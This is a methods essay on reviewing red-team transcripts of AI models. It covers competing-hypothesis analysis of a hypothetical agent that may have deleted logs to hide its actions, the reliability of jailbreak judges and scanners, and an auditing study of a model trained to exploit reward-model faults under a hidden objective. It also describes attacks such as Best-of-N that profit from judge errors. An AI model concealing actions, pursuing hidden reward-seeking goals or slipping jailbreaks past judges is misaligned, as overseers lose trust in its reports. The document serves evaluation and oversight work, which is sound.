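1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. Keep any that are merely unproven. Heuer's example is deception. A well-planned deception leaves little evidence, so finding none is not enough to rule it out.
2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each explanation. Include things that ought to be there if it were true but are missing.
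3. Draw a matrix with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart, but keep a record of it.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the likeliest.
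6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if the few decisive pieces of evidence were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

The third step depends on what Heuer calls diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between explanations. A high temperature tells a doctor that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is. For the deleted log, a short matrix might look like this:

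| Evidence | Misread instruction | Environment fault | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is gone | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The agent also deletes logs when it has nothing to hide | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The missing log caught the reviewer's attention, but it can't help distinguish between the explanations. The agent's behaviour in harmless runs counts against concealment. The other two explanations remain tied, with no marks against either in the matrix.

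### The deleted log in numbers

Probabilities can break the tie. The reviewer starts with a prior for each explanation, meaning its probability before considering the new evidence. Past investigations of similar failures are one source of priors. The reviewer then estimates a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Bayes' theorem combines them:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all explanations)

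The posterior is the updated probability. Suppose the evidence is that the agent also deletes logs when it has nothing to hide.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Environment fault | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Concealment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The probability of concealment falls from 10% to 2%. The other two probabilities both rise, and a misread instruction remains the best explanation.

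Evidence that is equally likely under all three explanations doesn't change their probabilities. Suppose the agent deleted the log in the last minute of the run, and would do so 80% of the time whatever the reason. Multiplying each explanation's starting probability by 0.8 gives 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, and dividing these by their sum, 0.8, gives back the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A reviewer who suspects concealment may still find the timing sinister, and a long list of such details can make the case feel strong even though none of them supports it.

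Reviewers could weight the evidence selectively by adjusting the likelihoods. A reviewer convinced of concealment might argue that a cunning agent would delete harmless logs too, as cover, and raise the likelihood of finding deleted logs in harmless runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Finding them would then lower the probability of concealment only from 10% to 8%. The argument could be right, so the reviewer should settle the likelihoods before searching the harmless runs. A 0.4 likelihood of deleted logs implies a 0.6 likelihood of intact ones, which would make intact logs weaker evidence of concealment. A reviewer who fixes both numbers in advance can't count either result as strong support for concealment.

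The same calculation shows how informative a search could be. With the original numbers, the likelihoods of finding that the agent leaves harmless logs alone are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 under the three explanations. That finding would raise the probability of concealment from 10% to only about 18%. The search could therefore provide stronger evidence against concealment than for it, and a reviewer would need other evidence before reporting concealment as a finding.

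Ignoring the priors would also change the answer. If all three explanations started out equally likely, the posteriors would be 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, and the reviewer would blame the environment.

Counting the same evidence twice is another risk, especially in collections full of near-copies. If a reviewer treats two nearly identical harmless runs as independent evidence, the probability of concealment drops to 0.4%. In an experiment reported in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if each were new information. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see.

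### Does the method work?

ACH became a standard part of intelligence training in the United States and Britain with very little testing. An early trial, which Cheikes and colleagues cite, found that it helped analysts with one problem but not with another.

In the battleship experiment, half of the participants used ACH. This table shows the correlation between participants' beliefs and their later ratings, so lower numbers mean less bias.

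| | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No analyst experience | 0.77 (5 people) | 0.19 (7 people) |
| Analyst experience | 0.18 (7 people) | 0.30 (5 people) |

ACH seems to have helped beginners a great deal but not professionals, perhaps because the professionals had little bias to remove. But the groups were tiny, and people using ACH rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end, when they had already reached a view. The researchers found no sign that this delay mattered among the experienced analysts, but they did not check it among the beginners, where the large difference appeared. ACH had no measurable effect on whether people stuck with their first answer.

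Dhami and colleagues ran a larger trial with 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had about 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, first took a half-day course in ACH. The analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language. The researchers could calculate the right answer from these numbers. The most likely tribe had a 46% chance and the next 31%.

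| What the analysts did | Taught ACH | Not taught ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all four tribes | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Took account of how informative each clue was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
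| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some totals are smaller because not everyone wrote down enough to score. Both groups did only slightly better than guessing, which would pick the right tribe a quarter of the time. The trial was too small to rule out that ACH raised or lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The frequent ties and the neglect of population shares both follow from the method. ACH reduces precise numbers to a five-point scale and has no step for priors, so it discards the information that separated the first two explanations of the deleted log.

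The analysts without ACH training showed little sign of confirmation bias. All 25 considered every tribe. Of the 20 whose reasoning the researchers could classify, 16 weighed evidence both for and against, and only four relied on supporting evidence alone. However, they had no favourite tribe at the outset, so they had little to be biased towards.

After the task, the same analysts rated how useful each clue was and how likely each tribe was in a questionnaire. The ACH group judged the clues much better, with ratings that had an average correlation of 0.68 with the clues' real value, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But their probabilities were no more accurate. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to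 chance.

Karvetski and Mandel list other disappointing results for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In a separate experiment, people gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH than before, and were not significantly more accurate than a control group.

### What defenders of the method reply

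One objection is that tribes and exact percentages are nothing like real intelligence work, where evidence is vague and sources may lie. Karvetski and Mandel designed a test to address this. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used words such as "likely", and the informants had reliability ratings. Participants first translated these terms into probabilities, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded from their own assumptions.

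The ACH group again showed no advantage. Both groups changed their minds too little, gave inconsistent answers to cases with the same structure, and gave probabilities totalling more than 100%. The ACH group also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither side. The researchers had expected this with statements that mention only one possibility, such as "there is a 50% chance that the suspect is a gang member". A scanner that reports a 50% chance of concealment could have the same effect on a reviewer. The participants were not analysts, so the experiment addresses the objection about evidence better than one about expertise.

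Dhami and colleagues reply more generally that if a method doesn't help with a tidy problem that supplies all the relevant evidence, they see no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That is reasonable for the scoring but not for the whole method, because the researchers in the battleship, tribe and graffiti experiments supplied the list of explanations. None of these experiments tested Heuer's first step, which is to brainstorm possible explanations with colleagues. A reviewer looking at a deleted log gets no such list, and can't weigh the evidence for an environment fault without first thinking of it. Brainstorming could help with that even if the scoring doesn't help.

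Another defence of ACH is that it makes reasoning visible. Heuer wrote that the matrix should not dictate the conclusion, and he valued it partly as an audit trail. Gustafson likewise argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured techniques make analysts spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives. The British trial gives this defence mixed support. The ACH group was far more likely to test its assumptions. However, nine of its 25 members reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, although a colleague could at least see the mismatch and ask about it.

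Defenders could also say that analysts in the trials used ACH carelessly. Only five of the 25 analysts taught ACH followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe. Most counted the evidence for and against, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it wastes less information. They also cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. If a red team adopts ACH, its reviewers will probably modify it too.

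Working in groups does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine groups of three students all used a collaborative form of ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, and groups whose members began with similar beliefs showed more of it. A review team made up only of people who built the model, or only of people hired to break it, may have the same problem.

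In computer security, *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes a version of the method for teams responding to attacks. The team uses the matrix to identify evidence that would clearly disprove an explanation, then looks for it. This suits transcript review because reviewers can often rerun a scenario, whereas the battleship investigators could not repeat the explosion. In the deleted-log case, a reviewer could repair the environment and rerun the task. If the deletions stopped, the environment would be the likely cause. The paper does not test the method, so its benefits are still unproven.

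### Averaging, training and simpler procedures

A team can also ask several people for probabilities and average them. In the tribe experiment, the 50 analysts' probabilities were off by an average of 23 percentage points per tribe. Adjusting each person's four numbers to add up to 100% cut the error to 15 points, and averaging all 50 adjusted sets cut it to nine. ACH had not reduced the error.

If a reviewer assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 to the three explanations for the deleted log, the total is 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. Subtracting a third of that excess from each leaves about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.17.

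When the researchers averaged random numbers in the same way, the error fell by a comparable amount, so much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme answers rather than from pooling what the analysts knew. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking. Most of the reduction in error came from adding a second and third person, and three reviewers is a practical number for a serious finding.

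Karvetski and Mandel report a later experiment in which people's averaged estimates were more accurate before they used ACH than afterward, and the gap grew with the size of the group. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. Reviewers should therefore write down their probabilities before they talk to each other or read the judge's explanation. Otherwise, the explanation could lead them all to the same error through automation bias.

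Training may reduce the bias directly. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested this on most of the national risk analysts in one European country, who forecast threats such as wars and pandemics, and found that it worked. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one session of an interactive game reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. The game measured each player's bias, explained it and gave personal feedback. People also become less likely to dismiss evidence they dislike when they imagine how they would respond if it had pointed the other way. A reviewer could do this in a minute by asking whether intact logs in the harmless runs would have seemed important.

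For junior staff, a fixed order of work may help more than a scoring matrix. In *Give Me Structure*, Kersten and colleagues (2023) studied first-level analysts in a security operations centre, who make the first decision on each alert. These analysts mostly rely on unwritten know-how and can investigate the same alert in very different ways. With a commercial centre, the researchers wrote a four-stage process for gathering and analysing information. In an experiment with ten of the centre's analysts, those who followed the process were about 2.5 times as likely to assess an alert correctly.

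That result comes from one workplace and very few people. It fits the battleship experiment, where structure seemed to help only beginners. Unlike ACH, the process tells analysts what to collect before they decide, so it can counter both selective search and stopping early. A similar procedure for the deleted log might require every reviewer to check the instructions, the environment's error messages and a few harmless runs before choosing a cause.

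### Searching for a hidden objective

Experiments with AI systems can avoid a weakness of the battleship study, because researchers can build the cause into a model and so know the right answer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. A reward model scores a language model's replies during training and may have faults, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers taught a language model about a list of supposed faults, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

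Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. They had three days to find any worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, much like an outside red team.

The three teams with full access all found the objective, but the fourth team did not. Between them, the three teams searched the training data, attacked the model with prompts that exposed its behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

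The deleted-log calculation suggests why access may have mattered so much. A model is about equally likely to put chocolate in an odd recipe whether it has a harmless quirk or is pursuing a high score, so reading more recipes does little to separate the two explanations. Even a reviewer with no confirmation bias can't use transcripts to choose between explanations that predict the same transcripts. Training documents about the faults of reward models, however, are far more likely to exist if the model is pursuing a high score.

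Only one team had restricted access, so differences in skill or luck could also explain its result. The teams also had good reason to expect a problem, and the model did have a hidden objective. The game therefore doesn't show how often they would have wrongly concluded that a harmless model had one, which is the error that confirmation bias would make more likely.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates the models using different sets of tools. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did little to improve the agent's conclusions. Similarly, the ACH group in the tribe experiment was much better at recognising the informative clues but no better at naming the tribe.

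## How reliable are automated judges and scanners as a first filter?

In a large exercise, an automated judge or scanner usually selects the transcripts that reviewers see. Reviewers can correct its false alarms, but they rarely see the failures it misses. Those misses also lower the measured attack success rate, so the system looks safer than it is.

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from jailbreak research, so it applies more directly to red-team review than studies of intelligence analysts do.

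### How judges reach a verdict

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) traces how judging has changed. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase, so evasive and useless replies counted too. Others used classifiers for toxic language, which can flag offensive replies that don't help an attacker and miss politely worded instructions for a weapon. Most judges are now language models. Developers train some on labelled examples and give others written criteria. One, called JADES, splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

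Mu ran six automated judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. JADES was the most accurate on the first set, at 92.3%, but its developers also built that set, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success. JADES was still the most accurate on the second set, at 95.2%.

The second set contained 330 replies, none of them plain refusals, and 73 were successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench, a judge that gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of these replies correctly, but a judge that flagged nothing would have been correct on about 78%. Only 64.7% of the replies JailbreakBench flagged were successful jailbreaks.

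Judges can also err in opposite directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the replies were harmful. The attack success rate according to each judge would be that share multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
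|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The same replies could therefore support a headline figure of 53% or 3%. The last three judges are small general-purpose models with a short prompt that Gao did not tune, so their recall is weak evidence of how a leading model would do. The HarmBench classifier had an advantage because the replies came from the set its developers had used to validate it. Still, the table shows that a judge with high precision can miss most harmful replies. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four but misses five harmful replies in six. A reviewer who read only the replies it flagged would not see these misses and would trust it too much, as Blair and Maron's lawyers trusted their searches.

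### Outputs that had already fooled one judge

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-team outputs differ from these in three ways. Attacks can distort a model's replies, for example by making them rambling or garbled. Each model has its own style, which may be new to the judge. Topics also vary in difficulty, with subtle propaganda harder to recognise than explicit violence.

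To test this, the researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and used five attack methods on four open-weight models. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies. People then labelled only the 6,642 replies it flagged, on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges.

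The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78% of the total) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the counts imply the reverse. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports that replies became less common as the rating rose from 1 to 5. If so, only about 22% of the replies StrongREJECT flagged in this collection were harmful.

The other judges did little to separate real flags from false ones. On a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, the four judges averaged 57% accuracy according to the paper's text, or 53% according to one of its captions, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. When the researchers sent the requests undisguised, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B.

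Moving a judge's threshold did not solve the problem. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply from Llama higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Pooling the judges did not help much either, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

The HarmBench classifier was about 90% accurate in Gao's comparison and 88% accurate on Mu's first set. Newer models and attacks may explain some of the difference, but how the replies were selected probably matters a great deal. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left replies that look harmful to a language model. Other language models are likely to make the same mistakes on them. The coin flip in the paper's title therefore describes a second judge checking the first one's flags, not a judge sorting a whole collection. If a red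 team adds a second judge to shorten its queue, that judge may still remove real jailbreaks almost as often as false alarms.

The study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it didn't flag. Schwinn and colleagues left these unlabelled because most were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

Their data also show how an attack can profit from a judge's mistakes. An attack called Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000. The chance of at least one false success is then

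1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

They recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are real jailbreaks and flags are independent, five flags will include at least one real jailbreak 71% of the time, and ten will 92% of the time. In practice, a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will probably misclassify similar ones, so the gain should be smaller.

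### Missing a quarter of the jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares how well leading companies' models resist jailbreaks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. Its judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply for compliance, for relevance to the attacker's goal, and for how many items it contains from a list of harmful details. A reply counts as a jailbreak only if it passes all three checks. FAR.AI had people label replies that the judge rejected as well as those it flagged.

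Members of the red team labelled 600 replies, and the evaluator agreed with them on 89.0%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real jailbreak | 188 | 58 | 246 |
| Not a jailbreak | 8 | 346 | 354 |
| Total | 196 | 404 | 600 |

The evaluator wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless replies, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including 20 of 60 in biology (33%) and five of 44 in cyber (11%).

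Requiring three passes keeps precision high at the expense of recall. If each check passed 91.4% of real jailbreaks independently, all three together would pass

0.914 × 0.914 × 0.914 ≈ 0.764

which is the recall the team observed. Search terms have the same effect when a searcher requires several of them at once.

The five labellers were experienced red-teamers but not experts in biology or the other subjects. They checked whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct. A convincing but useless protocol could therefore count as a jailbreak, and a biologist might reclassify some of the 20 biology cases.

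Timm and colleagues improved the labels by having reviewers recheck the 84 replies on which the evaluator and the first labeller disagreed. The reviewers saw neither verdict and changed 18 labels. The share of jailbreaks the evaluator missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and agreement rose from 86% to 89%. Nobody rechecked the other 516 replies this way. Rechecking only disagreements can only raise the agreement figure, and it doesn't correct any mistakes that the labellers and the evaluator shared.

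Misses of this size could affect the leaderboard, which counts a jailbreak as "universal" if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject. If the evaluator misses a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average and fall short. A random search over 1,000 jailbreaks found no universal one in biology on any of the four flagship models, and the evaluator's misses may be part of the reason. They can't be the whole reason, because ten jailbreaks designed with expert guidance met the 75% threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

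The team acknowledges that it may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argues that the ranking of models still holds because error rates were similar across them. The evidence for this covers only two models. The evaluator missed 24.7% of real jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. The second review found no real jailbreaks in the 200 labelled replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the share the evaluator misses on those models is unknown.

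### When people label only what the tool flagged

Medical researchers call the gap in Schwinn and colleagues' labels verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many of the other men have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of diagnostic research, explains that confirming only positive results makes a test's recall look too high.

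For example, in the earlier table of 1,000 transcripts, a team that labels only the 72 flagged transcripts will find 24 real problems and 48 false alarms, and will correctly calculate precision as 33%. But the team won't see the six problems the tool missed, so the tool's recall will appear to be 100% instead of 80%.

A milder form of the problem arises when a team labels flagged and unflagged transcripts in the wrong proportions. Flags are usually rare, so teams often label about as many flagged transcripts as unflagged ones. Each unflagged transcript in the sample then represents many more unread transcripts than each flagged one does. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, adjusted for this when testing scanners on AI agents' transcripts. One scanner caught 14 of the 20 real problems in the labelled sample,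 a recall of 70%. Weighting each transcript by the number it represented lowered the scanner's recall to 25%.

The leaderboard's published recall is not adjusted for how the replies were sampled. Of its 600 replies, 400 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, in a sample designed to balance flagged and unflagged replies. Among the 206 unflagged replies from these two models, 58 (28%) were real jailbreaks. If the evaluator flagged only a fifth of all attempts on these models, and the sampled replies were typical of the flagged and unflagged groups they came from, it would catch about 194 jailbreaks and miss about 225 in every 1,000 attempts, for a recall of 46%. The 23.6% miss rate describes the labelled sample and may be far too low for the full test.

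*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, though equal sampling limits it too. People checked equal numbers of apparent successes and failures from two judges that decided whether attacks on AI agents had worked, and agreed with the judges 94% and 98% of the time. Every error was a false success, meaning a failed attack marked as successful. The judges' task was clearer here, because an attack counted only if the agent visibly did what the attacker wanted. But the researchers caution that the judges may have missed successful attacks outside the sample, even though the audit found no misses. If most attacks fail, even a small share of misses among the apparent failures could outnumber the false successes.

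Statistical methods for correcting verification bias were inadequate in the prostate study's simulations when there were few false negatives, so they cannot replace labelling unflagged transcripts.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Once a team has measured a tool's errors, it can estimate how many transcripts contain real problems. Besides recall, it needs the tool's specificity, which is the share of harmless transcripts that the tool correctly leaves unflagged. Flags come from real problems that the tool catches and harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake:

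flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimating recall and specificity from a labelled sample.

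Suppose a tool flags 5% of transcripts, its recall is 0.764, as in the leaderboard's sample, and its specificity is 0.97. The true rate is then

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.764 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.734 ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7%. Out of 10,000 transcripts, the tool would flag 500, of which about 208 would be real problems and 292 false alarms. It would miss another 64. About 42% of its flags would be real, even though it handles 97% of harmless transcripts correctly.

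Schwinn and colleagues multiply the flagged rate by precision, a simpler correction that Gao also recommends. Here, that gives 5% × 0.42, or 2.1%. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the 64 missed problems, so it works best for judges with high recall.

Small differences in specificity matter a great deal when problems are rare. This table keeps the flagged rate at 5% and recall at 0.764.

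| Specificity | True rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.3% | 81% |
| 98% | 4.0% | 62% |
| 97% | 2.7% | 42% |
| 96% | 1.4% | 21% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms alone would account for every flag. With a specificity of 94%, the formula gives a negative rate, which suggests that the specificity estimate is wrong for this collection.

Few teams can measure specificity to within a percentage point. Even with 354 harmless replies, the 95% confidence interval for the leaderboard's false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. In the example, those two values give true failure rates of 5.2% and 0.8%. The interval for recall matters much less, giving true rates between 2.6% and 3.0%. A team therefore needs many labeled harmless transcripts to estimate how common a rare failure is, and many labeled real failures to estimate how many its tool misses.

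The formula is also more sensitive to errors in the flagged rate when the tool is weak. The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is 0.734 in the example, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the estimate by about 1.4 points. For a judge with 57% accuracy on a balanced set, like the average in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the denominator is only 0.14, and the same error changes the estimate by about seven points. If the denominator is zero, the tool flags harmful and harmless transcripts equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its flags.

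### Comparing two systems with the same judge

People often use attack success rates to decide which of two models is safer, or whether a new version has improved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured rates can differ when the true rates are the same, even if the same judge scores both systems. In the paper's example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The recall and specificity below are calculated from the paper's figures.

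| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's recall | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge more readily calls its replies harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study of real models in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Judge errors can also distort comparisons of attacks. An attack that adds strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce incoherent replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

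Correcting both rates with the same error figures can make matters worse. If a team measured the judge's errors on System A and used them to correct the result for System B, it would get

(0.60 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.84 − 1) ≈ 0.73

The corrected figure is further from the true rate of 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.6 is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that this risk generally grows as the judge gets weaker. A team comparing two models should label replies from both, and a team comparing January's model with March's should not assume the old error figures still apply.

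### Scanners that read whole transcripts

Jailbreak judges usually assess one reply to one request, while scanners often have to find a problem somewhere in a long agent run. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner that was 99% accurate, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Mohl and colleagues scanned for four harder problems in tests of AI agents' abilities: tasks the agent could pass by guessing, tasks that exposed the answer, broken tools, and unclear instructions about the answer's format. They gave two models the same scanner prompts and compared the results with human grades on 742 transcripts.

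| Problem | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable task | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Exposed answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |

Overall accuracy was between 82% and 93%, but most of the problems again don't show up in those figures. For example, GPT-5.4's scanner for broken tools was 88% accurate, but five out of six of its flags were false alarms.

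Many errors came from missing information about what the test's designers intended. In one benchmark, the agent was supposed to install missing software itself, but GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a broken tool. In another, the agent talked with a simulated customer over several turns, and GPT-5.4 wrongly reported the conversation as an information leak. Security analysts would recognise these as benign triggers. A red-team scanner will make similar mistakes if its prompt doesn't explain which files an agent may share or which tools the agent should have.

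Counting a transcript as flagged if either model flagged it raised recall for unclear formats to 61%, with 30% precision. Recall changed little or not at all for guessable tasks and broken tools, where GPT-5.4 alone caught most of what the two models caught together.

These figures are rough. Reviewers found only ten transcripts with broken tools, so GPT-5.4's recall of 74% has a confidence interval from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while grading, which may have made them agree with it more often. But Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize their scanners' performance, and a team that adapts one to a single kind of test should do better. The work covers flaws in tests rather than harmful behaviour, though a red team looking for failures that nobody planned faces a similar task, because it has to describe the problem in advance and often needs context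 from outside the transcript.

### Agents that investigate before deciding

Some newer tools look for more evidence before closing a case. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested such agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. Of the alerts, 225 related to an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before dismissing each alert or passing it to an analyst. All of them used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, but organised the work in five different ways.

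The best approach missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The best was also the simplest, making a few searches and deciding in one pass. Approaches that used more computation to repeat investigations or review their own work did worse.

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that they looked in the wrong place. Agents that chose each search based on the last result dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when their searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. About a third of all missed attacks followed investigations that found no records.

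Asking agents to review their own decisions made them less accurate overall. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones in one approach, and corrected 25 but reversed 132 in another. The agents also didn't check more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, even though a dismissed alert gets no further attention.

The five approaches made different mistakes. Passing on every alert that at least one of them marked for escalation would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, along with 143 harmless ones.

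Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third rules on it. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. That is a large improvement, but the researchers tested the system on the same alerts whose failures had guided its design. The alerts were also unusually easy to separate, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts without a false alarm. Nobody could have known that in advance, but it makes the test weak evidence of how the system would perform when attacks and ordinary activity set off the same rules.

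The failures are more useful to red teams than the scores. For example, an agent that searches a long transcript for signs of data theft may find nothing because the stolen file had an unexpected name. Before closing the transcript, the agent should have to record what it searched for and which parts it read.

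## Do analysts work better when a tool sorts their queue?

Analysts find more problems per hour when a tool sorts their queue, mostly because they stop opening the items it ranks low. When they do open an item the tool has marked safe, they are more likely to miss a problem in it than they would be without the tool. The most careful measurement of both effects comes from a trial on phishing emails, so applying it to transcripts is an extrapolation.

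### A randomised trial on phishing emails

Many companies ask staff to report emails that look like phishing, and security analysts then work out which of those emails are phishing. Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's AI agent for this job in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, so this is a vendor's test of its own product.

The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. The control group (52 people) received emails in random order and had no AI. The aware group (56) received emails with those flagged by the agent at the top, and saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email. The blind group (59) received emails in the same order as the aware group, but nobody told them that an agent had produced it.

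Each analyst judged whether each of 25 emails was malicious, using screenshots, links, attachments and the email's text. They earned between $15 and $85 depending on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email counted four times as much as a safe one.

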